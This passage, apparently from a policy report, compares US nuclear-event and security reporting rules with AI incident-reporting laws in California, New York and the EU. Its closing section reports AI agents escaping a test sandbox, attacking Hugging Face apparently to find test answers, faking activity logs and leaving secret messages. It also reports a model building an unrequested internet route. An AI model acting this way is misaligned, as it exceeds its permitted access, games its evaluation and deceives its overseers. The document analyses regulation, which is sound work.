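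The 2017 order also introduced differences in reporting, because sites could add requirements and each programme office decided which Informational reports, including those on near misses, would enter the central database. A site with many near misses in the database may be dangerous, or its programme office may want them all entered. The order assigned the Department's Office of Enterprise Assessments to assess how the order worked in practice, but even a perfect audit of classifications could not make near-miss counts comparable between sites.

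### What the 2025 order left out

The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) has seven groups of reporting criteria and no levels. It has no criteria for near misses, management concerns or unreviewed safety questions. Contractors must report a criticality accident, but the order no longer includes criteria for reporting the loss of controls that prevent one. Its section on breaches of technical safety requirements excludes criticality, so a facility that is one control away from a criticality accident may have nothing to report under this order unless another criterion applies.

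Reporting requirements became stricter for the remaining criteria. Under the 2017 order, a degraded safety system was a Low occurrence, with a written report due in ten business days. The 2025 order requires a written report in two business days and a final report that includes any causes identified. It therefore requires fuller reports on a shorter list of problems, most of which involve a system failure, a broken rule or harm that has already occurred.

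The order is also carelessly drafted. Its table allows 90 days for the final report, but its text allows 60. A note refers readers to a separate criterion for late tests, but the order contains no such criterion.

### The government as owner and overseer

The Department of Energy owns most of the sites it oversees, pays the contractors and depends on their work, whereas the NRC regulates plants owned by others. This lets the department write reporting duties into contracts and order work to stop. Its contractors notify a representative who already monitors the facility, while a commercial plant must call NRC headquarters. The 2017 order also provided for automatic public posting of final reports, without classified or controlled information. The 2025 order does not mention public posting.

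The disadvantage is that a serious report can delay the Department's own projects and embarrass it. The 2017 order listed damage to the Department's "credibility" as a reason to report. That criterion may bring problems to senior officials quickly, but it gives them no reason to tell anyone else.

The Department can also change its orders with much less public scrutiny than the NRC faced in 2000, when it published its proposals and answered comments. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed in January that the Department had rewritten over a dozen orders and shared them with reactor companies but not the public. The new orders are more than 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds, and they raise the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The Department said the cuts would help innovation "without jeopardizing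 safety". Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, argued that relaxing standards in secret would not build the public trust that nuclear power needs.

The Department had made the orders public by late February, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The orders are for a programme of experimental commercial reactors, several of them outside the national laboratories. A presidential order had called for at least three of the reactors to be running by 4 July 2026. The NRC would historically have regulated such designs, but for these reactors the Department was responsible both for meeting the deadline and for deciding which problems operators had to report.

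## Nuclear security reports on attempted intrusions and weakened safeguards

Under the Department of Energy's 2017 order, most security events went through different reporting channels from accidents and near misses. The NRC also has separate security rules for commercial plants, which require licensees to report some failed intrusion attempts and some faults that nobody exploited. A "safeguard" in these rules is a measure against theft or sabotage, such as a fence, an alarm or a guard.

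### A call or a log entry

The older rules were section 73.71 of the NRC's regulations and Appendix G to Part 73. Appendix G, as reprinted by FindLaw, divided security events into two lists. Licensees had to telephone the NRC within an hour about any event on the first list and record any event on the second in a log at the site within 24 hours.

The first list began with the theft of nuclear material, significant damage to a reactor, and tampering that interrupted its operation. The licensee had to call if it had even "reason to believe" that someone had committed, attempted or credibly threatened any of these acts. It also had to call if an unauthorised person entered a restricted part of the site, or if anyone brought in contraband or tried to.

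Both lists covered any "failure, degradation, or discovered vulnerability" that could let someone in without permission or unnoticed. Which list applied depended on whether the licensee had taken a compensatory measure, meaning a temporary substitute for the weakened safeguard. Suppose an alarm fails on a door into the invented plant's protected area, the zone inside its security fence. If the security manager posts a guard at the door, the licensee logs the fault. If nobody covers the door, the licensee must call within the hour, even if no one came near it.

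Under the safety rules, a licensee may not have to report a failed backup generator if another one works. Under the security rules, a licensee that posted a guard at a door with a security fault no longer had to report the fault by telephone, but still had to log it.

Appendix G treated attempts less consistently. An actual entry always required a call, but its list did not mention attempted entry. If guards stopped someone climbing the fence and had no reason to suspect theft or sabotage, the licensee might only have had to log the attempt, under a general heading for other acts that could weaken security.

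Section 73.71 required a written report within 60 days of each call, according to FindLaw's copy. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relaxed its safety deadlines in 2000, the Commission told its staff to consider similar changes for security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) recorded a suggestion to extend the one-hour limit to eight hours.

### The 2023 rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced the single one-hour reporting deadline with four deadlines. It also added a requirement to report suspicious activity and let some licensees use weapons that other laws would forbid. The table lists the main reporting triggers for plants from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping*, with an invented example of each.

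| Deadline | Main triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call within 15 minutes | A security response to an actual or imminent attack, or an official warning of one within 12 hours | Guards respond to an armed assault at the gate |
| Call within 1 hour | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of nuclear material, serious damage, or tampering that interrupts the reactor; an official warning of a later attack | Police warn of an attack planned for next week |
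| Call within 4 hours | Actual or attempted unauthorised entry; contraband; a lost guard's weapon; a newly recognised vulnerability that could defeat the plant's protective strategy | Guards stop a man climbing the fence |
| Call within 8 hours | A weakness that could let someone in and that the licensee did not cover in time; tampering that does not interrupt the reactor | A door alarm fails and no guard arrives in the time allowed |
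| Log within 24 hours | The same kind of weakness, covered in time | A door alarm fails and a guard arrives in time |

The new reporting deadlines are shorter for attacks and longer for most other events. A security weakness with no compensatory measures in place used to require a call within one hour, but the deadline is now eight hours. The four-hour category expressly covers attempted entry, so a person climbing the fence must be reported regardless of intent.

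The call due within 15 minutes can be very short, but the licensee must identify the plant, the type of attack, and whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The licensee may call the police first if it needs their help. The NRC can then ask for an open telephone line, but the licensee may finish urgent work to stabilise and defend the plant before setting one up.

The four-hour trigger for a newly recognised vulnerability is stricter than the trigger for a failed alarm because it makes no exception for a weakness that the licensee has already covered. It applies if the vulnerability could prevent the guards from protecting a "target set", a group of equipment and operator actions on which the plant's security strategy is based. The licensee must therefore report such a flaw in its plan even if every alarm works, much as the safety rules treat a design error.

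Licensees can retract a report made by phone, as they can under the safety rules. For example, if police conclude that a man on a site's fence had no malevolent intent, the licensee can explain this to the NRC and withdraw the report. It can also reclassify an event as one to record in its log.

Licensees must report suspicious activity even if no one has attempted an intrusion. If staff notice someone apparently studying the plant's defences, the licensee has four hours to assess the matter and report it, first to the local police, then to the FBI, and then to the NRC. It need not report activity that it judges innocent. According to the regulation, attackers usually gather information before they act, which gives the authorities a chance to stop them.

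Licensees had to comply with the 2023 notification rules by 8 January 2024. The industry asked for exemptions from some of the definitions and deadlines and from the procedure for contacting air traffic control towers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with many of the industry's complaints by revising three guides in 2024. One of them, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records*, describes ways of complying that NRC staff accept. At a public meeting in July 2025, the NRC discussed other complaints, which could be resolved only by changing the rules.

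### What the log is for

The licensee keeps log entries at the site, where inspectors can read them, and uses them to look for trends. It does not send them to the NRC individually. Each entry must include the cause, any human error, the compensatory measure, and whether the same thing has failed before. The licensee can keep a separate log or use its corrective action programme, the system plants already use to track faults and repairs. If it uses the programme, it may restrict access to the sensitive parts.

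The rule requires a call within four hours if a guard's rifle is missing, but missing ammunition only requires a log entry, and only if more than five rounds are missing.

Under this design, the NRC does not get a call about every broken camera. Licensees also have a good reason to compensate for a weakness quickly, because doing so avoids both the call and the written report. Whether a guard arrived in time is fairly easy to establish, so it leaves less room for argument than whether a degraded condition is "significant".

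Nobody outside the plant sees the log entries unless an inspector reads them. If the same model of alarm fails at ten plants and each plant posts a guard in time, each manager will log an isolated fault, and the NRC may not connect the ten failures. The logging rule also sets no limit on how long a guard can stand in for a broken alarm, although a plant's security plan might.

### Attacks on computers

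In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear plants to have cybersecurity programmes but did not require them to report attacks. Plants reported attacks voluntarily, and the agency worried that it would learn of some late or not at all. The NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015) made reporting compulsory from 2 May 2016.

The tiers in section 73.77, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications*, depend on what the attack did or could have done:

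- The licensee must call within one hour if an attack harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness function.
- It has four hours if an attack could have caused such harm, or if it suspects an attack by someone with access to the systems.
- It has eight hours to report signs that someone may be gathering information for an attack.
- It must record weaknesses in its cybersecurity programme within 24 hours.

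The NRC first proposed to classify cyber events the way it classified physical ones, by whether the licensee had compensated for the weakness. Commenters pointed out that the plants' cybersecurity plans did not define "compensatory", and the NRC agreed to drop the test. A guard can stand at a door whose alarm has failed, but it is harder to say what would properly replace a failed software control. AI developers would probably face the same difficulty if a rule depended on whether they had compensated for a faulty filter.

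The NRC received 14 submissions on its 2011 proposal, which also covered physical security, and most of the comments came from the Nuclear Energy Institute. One commenter wanted the reporting rule to cover attacks that "would" cause harm instead of those that "could". Others wanted it limited to malicious acts. The NRC refused both requests because it wanted to hear about potential consequences regardless of intent. However, its guide let plants record rather than report accidental events that posed no threat to security.

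Another commenter suggested replacing the four- and eight-hour limits with a single 24-hour limit to reduce reporting violations. The NRC replied that an attacker could target many plants at once, so an early warning from one could help the others defend themselves. That argument also applies to failed attacks, since the next plant's defences may be weaker.

By June 2026 no licensee had reported a cybersecurity event under section 73.77. The NRC says licensees have reported such events under the safety and physical-security rules instead. The absence of reports may therefore mean only that the section was redundant. It doesn't show that nobody attacked the plants' computers, or that the plants would have noticed every attempt.

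### Why the public sees little

A written security report must list the affected equipment, the root cause and the date by which the licensee will finish repairs. Publishing it could therefore show an intruder where a weakness is and how long it will last.

Much of the information in these reports is Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified information about security. Licensees must follow special rules for marking, storing and sending reports that contain it. In an emergency they may discuss it with the NRC on an ordinary telephone, because speed then matters more than secrecy. Classified information normally requires a secure line. If that line is down, the licensee must still call on time but leave out the classified details.

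Secrecy makes the system hard for outsiders to judge. In 1999 Public Citizen was able to count design-basis reports plant by plant and criticise the NRC's enforcement. An outside group could hardly do the same for security weaknesses, and it could not use the logs at all because they stay at the sites. Publishing totals by type of event, without naming plants, would help an attacker much less than publishing the details of each event. An AI developer reporting an attempt to steal its model's weights would have similar reasons to withhold the details.

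Expert review inside the government is limited too. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a notice of 17 November about the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent committee that advised on the 2000 reporting changes. The notice excludes physical security and threat assessment from the committee's reviews.

### The June 2026 proposal

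The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would remove the written report that now follows a telephone call due within 15 minutes or eight hours. It would keep the telephone deadlines and most written reports that follow calls due within one hour or four hours.

The NRC gives a different reason for each tier. After an attack, its own staff would go to the plant promptly and document what happened, so a report from the licensee 60 days later would add little. Events in the eight-hour tier have low security significance, and inspectors could follow up on them at their next routine visit.

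The first reason is fairly convincing. The second is weaker, because the eight-hour tier includes weaknesses that the licensee failed to cover in time, as well as some tampering with reactor controls. In the written report, the licensee must explain the root cause and say whether earlier repairs failed. In 2015, a commenter asked the NRC to drop written reports after several kinds of four- and eight-hour cyber calls. The NRC answered that the reports provide information that may not be available at the time of the call.

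The proposal would also abolish the separate cyber notifications under section 73.77, which nobody has used. Licensees would instead report a cyber event under the safety or physical-security rules, depending on which function it affected. But section 73.77 expressly covers attacks that could have caused harm and did not. In its explanation, the NRC does not say how the other rules would treat every failed attack. For example, an unsuccessful attack on a plant's emergency communications may not clearly fit any of their triggers.

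Smaller changes would add the theft of spent fuel from a plant to the notification rule and correct a mistake about how long licensees must keep records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but this estimate includes savings from changes to drug testing and guard training. In the NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security".

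Edwin Lyman disagreed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He said the aim was simply to save reactor owners money. He objected mainly to letting plants rely on local police instead of their own armed guards, and to a new security objective that he said would allow a worse release than Three Mile Island's. He did not discuss event notifications, but he said the NRC had recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, whose director is still supposed to receive a copy of every written security report.

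Comments on the proposed security rule closed on 27 July. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed 23 November as the final rule's publication date. The NRC published two notices that day, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), but neither was the security rule, and the final version had not appeared by late November. Under the proposal, licensees would have 180 days from publication to comply.

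Other changes in the proposal could affect reporting more than the loss of some written reports, because they would reduce requirements for drills and reviews. Plants discover some vulnerabilities through these exercises and reviews, and they must discover a vulnerability before they can log it or call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one annually. Plants would also no longer have to review their security programmes every 24 months. The NRC argues that existing plants have mature programmes and can manage with less.

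## The dispute since 2018 over dropping immediate nuclear notifications

Since 2018, the nuclear industry has wanted to keep the written reports on safety events but end every telephone call that does not concern a declared emergency. The June 2026 security proposal would instead keep the telephone calls about security events and drop some of the written reports that follow them.

### The 2018 petition

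In February 1980, eleven months after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began requiring plants to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. After several amendments, the rule listed 11 types of nonemergency event, which plants had to report within one, four or eight hours. In August 2018 Bill Pitesa of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry group, petitioned the agency to delete all 11.

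Pitesa argued that plants already tell the NRC's resident inspectors about such events, and that the inspectors can inform their managers. He said the calls distracted key staff while they were dealing with the event. He also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never used the four- and eight-hour calls to take prompt action to protect the public.

The petition drew 16 comments, none of them from a state. Eleven came from the institute and plant operators, who supported it. A private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation opposed it. Some operators complained that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to long arguments within their companies or with the NRC. One operator estimated that each licensee evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to require a call.

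In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC rejected most of Pitesa's reasoning but agreed to review each type of call. It said that plants tell resident inspectors about events voluntarily and that inspectors are not always available. If a safety system started on a Friday night, the inspector might not hear about it until Monday morning. The NRC also records calls to its headquarters, but nobody would record a conversation at the plant.

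The Commission, the appointees who head the agency, had told the staff in July 2021 to start work on a rule. The staff were not to pursue changes that made resident inspectors responsible for gathering, checking and passing on information that licensees now provide. They were also to stop if the benefits did not justify the costs, or if the rule would "unacceptably degrade" the NRC's awareness of events.

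### Six calls to drop and five to keep

In November 2022 the staff published a regulatory basis, which explains the reasons for a rule before the agency proposes it. They recommended dropping six of the calls and keeping five. The 12 comment submissions did not change these recommendations. In the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024; SECY-24-0049), the staff asked the Commission in June 2024 to approve a draft rule that would drop the same six calls.

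| Reason for the call | Current limit | 2024 draft | Matching criterion for a written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | Drop | Yes |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have | 4 hours | Drop | Yes |
| Valid start of another listed safety system | 8 hours | Drop | Yes |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | Drop | No |
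| Contaminated person taken to an offsite medical facility | 8 hours | Drop | No |
| Major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, respond or communicate offsite | 8 hours | Drop | No |
| Deliberate departure from technical specifications in an emergency | 1 hour | Keep | Yes |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours | Keep | Yes |
| Trip of a reactor that is sustaining a chain reaction | 4 hours | Keep | Yes |
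| Seriously degraded barrier | 8 hours | Keep | Yes |
| Unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety | 8 hours | Keep | Yes |

The staff wanted to drop calls about events that were unimportant to safety, did not require prompt NRC action, or could be tracked in other ways. Licensees could also report certain events through an online portal instead of by telephone.

The call about a possible loss of a safety function is the most important of the six. Under the draft, the hypothetical plant with the wrong oil in both emergency generators would no longer have to call for that reason, and its written report could arrive 60 days after the discovery. The loss of both generators is hard to dismiss as unimportant to safety, so dropping this call makes sense only if the NRC doesn't need to act quickly or has another way to find out.

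The NRC would often find out another way, because the licensee would still have to call within four hours of starting a shutdown required by the technical specifications. But it would not have to make that call if the reactor was already shut down, or if mechanics made one generator reliable before the shutdown had to begin. Some safety systems have only one train, and a plant may be allowed to run for a time without it, so the NRC might not receive any call about the lost function.

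The loss of both generators might also count as an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety. The licensee would then still have to call the NRC, though possibly not until an evaluation was complete. The draft would therefore drop a test that licensees have applied for decades and make the NRC rely more on a test that licensees often dispute.

### Small savings

In the *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, NRC staff estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the life of the rule, with future amounts discounted at 7 per cent a year, or $4.7 million at 3 per cent. At the 7 per cent rate, after the costs of making the change, the NRC would gain about $2.2 million and the industry about $1.7 million. State and local governments would lose about $250,000, because some of them require the same notifications and would have to adjust.

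The industry had complained about the burden, but the NRC would save more than the industry would. The estimated savings are uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million, mainly because nobody knows how many calls plants would otherwise make. The summary of costs and benefits includes no dollar value for learning about events later.

The draft might not save operators much of the effort they complained about. A licensee would have more time, but it would still have to decide whether a condition "could have prevented" a safety function, because the rule on written reports uses the same words. The draft would also keep the calls whose criteria use the words "seriously" and "significantly".

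Some of the deleted calls take little work. The NRC said in 2021 that a licensee knows immediately when it is issuing a news release, so it needs only to telephone. Calls about lost emergency capabilities were once a heavier burden, with hundreds of reports a year. Clearer industry guidance on that criterion, which the NRC endorsed in 2014, cut the number to about 50 or 60 without a change to the rule.

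### Whether the NRC needs to know within hours

The NRC answered Pitesa's claim about prompt action with a count of its reactive inspections, which it carries out in response to particular events. It carried out 140 from 2006 to 2018, an average of about 11 a year, but only four in 2018. The NRC said that nonemergency calls can trigger the evaluation that leads to such an inspection. It did not say how many of the 140 began with a call, or which type of call, so the total is weak evidence about the six types that the staff later proposed to drop.

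The NRC also gave two examples from 2015. In one, it decided to send a special inspection team within about 24 hours after both reactors at Calvert Cliffs tripped. This shows that an early call can be useful to the NRC, but the draft would still require a call about a reactor trip.

The event at the Pilgrim plant is a better argument against the draft. In January a winter storm cut off the plant's grid power and the reactor tripped. About ten hours after its first notification, the plant made a second to report complications, including the failure of equipment meant to help control the event. The NRC's response centre began monitoring the plant, although the event did not meet the criteria for activating the emergency plan. The draft would have required the first notification because the reactor had tripped. The second resembles the reports of lost safety functions that the draft would drop,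 although the NRC did not identify which criterion applied.

Neither example fully refutes Pitesa. The NRC did not say it reached its decision on Calvert Cliffs within the four or eight hours he had in mind, and monitoring Pilgrim was not in itself a measure to protect the public. But the NRC has never said that the calls exist only to let it intervene within hours. When it set the eight-hour limit in 2000, it wanted enough notice to start an inspection within about a day, and a report that arrives after 60 days is too late for that.

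Written reports would not replace all the calls, because three of the six have no matching report. Commenters specifically asked the NRC in 2019 to keep those three, and the agency defended them in 2021. It said it might need to act immediately if a plant lost its ability to assess an emergency and had no adequate substitute. It also wanted to know when a contaminated person left the site, because that person might carry radioactive material away. In 2024 the staff proposed to drop all three calls without adding written reports for them.

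### Two dissenting views from the staff

One NRC employee formally refused to agree with the 2024 paper, which the agency calls a nonconcurrence. The employee's first objection was that the draft conflicted with the NRC's commitment to openness. The NRC normally posts event notifications on its website by the next business day, and the staff accepted that the public would learn of some events later. The public would have to wait for the written report for three types of event, and for the other three might have to rely on an inspection report or the plant's own announcement, if there was one. The objection is correct about the delay, although operators said the notifications contained too little detail to be much use to other plants.

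The employee also argued that the draft would shift work to resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. The staff replied in the paper that inspectors would not have to gather, verify or communicate anything beyond what existing processes require. That may formally satisfy the Commission's condition, but the NRC expected to stay informed through routine inspections and written reports. Until a written report arrived weeks later, headquarters would depend largely on what inspectors noticed and chose to pass on. In 2021 the agency had made a similar argument against Pitesa, saying that if inspectors had to take over the reporting, it was evidently still necessary.

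The employee's third objection, which followed from this, was that the regulatory basis had not shown that the NRC could make up for its reduced awareness without relying on the inspectors. The staff admitted that awareness would be "delayed" but considered the remaining information sufficient for events of this significance. The Commission had prohibited only an "unacceptable" loss, so the disagreement was partly about how much delay to accept. The Pilgrim case suggests that even a day's delay could matter in a complicated event.

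The last objection was that the staff had not fully considered new reactor designs. The paper called the draft "technology-inclusive" only when describing the new ways to submit a report. Operators have less experience of how a new design fails, which is a reason to want early notice from them.

A second dissent, called an alternate view, proposed a compromise. Licensees would still have to call about emergency cooling, starts of safety systems and lost safety functions, but might be given more than eight hours to do so. They would also still have to call about lost emergency capabilities, or the staff would at least have to ask the states how dropping that requirement might affect their plans to protect the public. North Carolina had raised a similar concern before the 2000 revision.

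The alternate view fits the evidence better than the draft does. A longer limit would let a shift crew deal with a failed pump before deciding whether to report it, and headquarters would still hear about the failure weeks before the written report. But the limit could not be much longer if the NRC still wanted to be able to start an inspection within about a day. The NRC analysed extending the reporting period and replacing some calls with written reports as alternatives, but the staff recommended neither.

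### Merged into a larger overhaul

The draft never appeared as a separate proposal. In a schedule dated 2 February 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still listed a publication date of 18 February for it, but noted that it had closed the docket and merged the work into a much larger rule. That rule, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", is part of the response to Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The Commission scheduled the final version for November 2026, about 15 months before the separate rule would have been finished.

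The six deletions on the 2024 list may not have survived the merger, so they may not be part of the NRC's current proposal. Hale reported that the proposal unveiled in September 2026 would "update" the requirements for nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping, but did not list individual calls. An update could keep all six deletions, restore some of the calls, or go as far as Pitesa wanted. It could also change the written reports, which would matter because the staff relied on those reports to justify dropping three of the calls.

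The staff had planned to give the public 60 days to comment on the 2024 draft. The larger proposal also covers earthquake design, control-room staffing and plant decommissioning but allows 30 days, so anyone who wants to keep a particular telephone notification has much more to read in half the time.

The executive order could also weaken the inspections that were supposed to make the calls unnecessary. According to LaFlamme, it directs the NRC to revise its reactor oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". He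 did not say how many were resident inspectors. But NRC staff based their 2024 assurance on the inspection programme at the time, and the agency would need to check it again before relying on it.

The larger rule has also fallen behind the February schedule. By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 31 March 2027 as the expected final date. When the NRC completed a separate rule on reusing government test data in autumn 2026, it called that rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the order, which implies that the overhaul was not yet final. The NRC may still change the proposal. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), in the National Law Review, reported that the NRC dropped two proposed restrictions on licensing hearings from another rule, published on 3 November under the same order. Until a final rule changes the requirements, plants must continue to make all 11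 types of call.

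## What AI incident rules require before harm occurs

California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires reports of "serious incidents". Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories must report many kinds of events even when no one has been hurt. The two state laws require this of AI developers for only one kind of event, and the European law does not clearly require any report before harm occurs.

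### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
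- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Intangible property counts, so a cyberattack that injures no one could qualify if it causes enough financial damage,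 though that damage is still harm.

Under a rule that covers only incidents that cause harm, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft leads to harm. A laboratory, by contrast, must report a missing vial of a select agent even if the vial is later found. Weights are easier to copy than a pathogen, and copying them leaves the original in place.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes access to weights that causes loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects from retaliation, but it doesn't widen what the company must report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

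AI incident rules can require a report before any harm only when a model deceives someone, not when the developer's own staff make a mistake. In the earlier hypothetical, a filter that blocks help with pathogens failed to run on one app's requests for three weeks. The developer would not have to report the failure, because no model deceived anyone.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Amending the report later is optional. Unlike a nuclear plant's written report, it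 doesn't have to cover the cause or the repairs.

The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public-records law. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised totals, which may reveal little because so few companies train such models. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a penalty for failing to do so, of up to $1 million per violation.

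Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must follow their published safety framework, and the state can penalise them if they do not. But they do not have to report a failure to follow it, whereas a nuclear plant must report operating in breach of its technical specifications.

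### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off its safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated environment to outside software libraries. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

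Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation.

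Later in August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Whether it also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. Snow had given his answer before METR published its report.

The exclusion fits another case better. KQED also describes a test from April in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and get a message out. Mythos succeeded, and then built a route to the wider internet. Any deception in the escape would have been part of what the researcher asked for, but it is less clear that the exclusion would cover the extra step.

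OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" means the requirement would cover some near misses. However, the quoted wording does not mention reporting, and it does not cover a failure that stays inside the developer's own network.

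### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the same four kinds of incident as California's law, in almost the same words.

The developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Leaving an investigation unfinished therefore gives a developer little extra time to report. It can sometimes give a nuclear licensee more time under the NRC staff's 2024 guidance on unanalysed conditions.

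Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will charge large developers for its running costs. The office may share the reports with other government bodies, but the public cannot request them. If the office accepts a federal reporting scheme as equivalent, developers using it must still send copies of their reports to New York.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

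The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguished this duty from the one for "high-risk" AI systems under Article 73.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can therefore qualify without injuring anyone, but a weakened safeguard does not qualify by itself.

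Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. Signatories therefore agree to track relevant information beforehand. The chapter also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with the EU's approach to data breaches, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

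Under the code's Commitment 9, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch media reports and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents to them. They must file an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action, so they are closer to a nuclear plant's written report than California's short statement is. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes the theft of model weights.

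AI incident reporting has been uneven so far. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that outside researchers had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident but would not say when. Mission Local reports that California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident.

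Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), OpenAI plans to develop its own standards for when and how to disclose such incidents.

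It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests on a model not yet on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing at that stage, so experts doubted that it applied to the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escaped its test and affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

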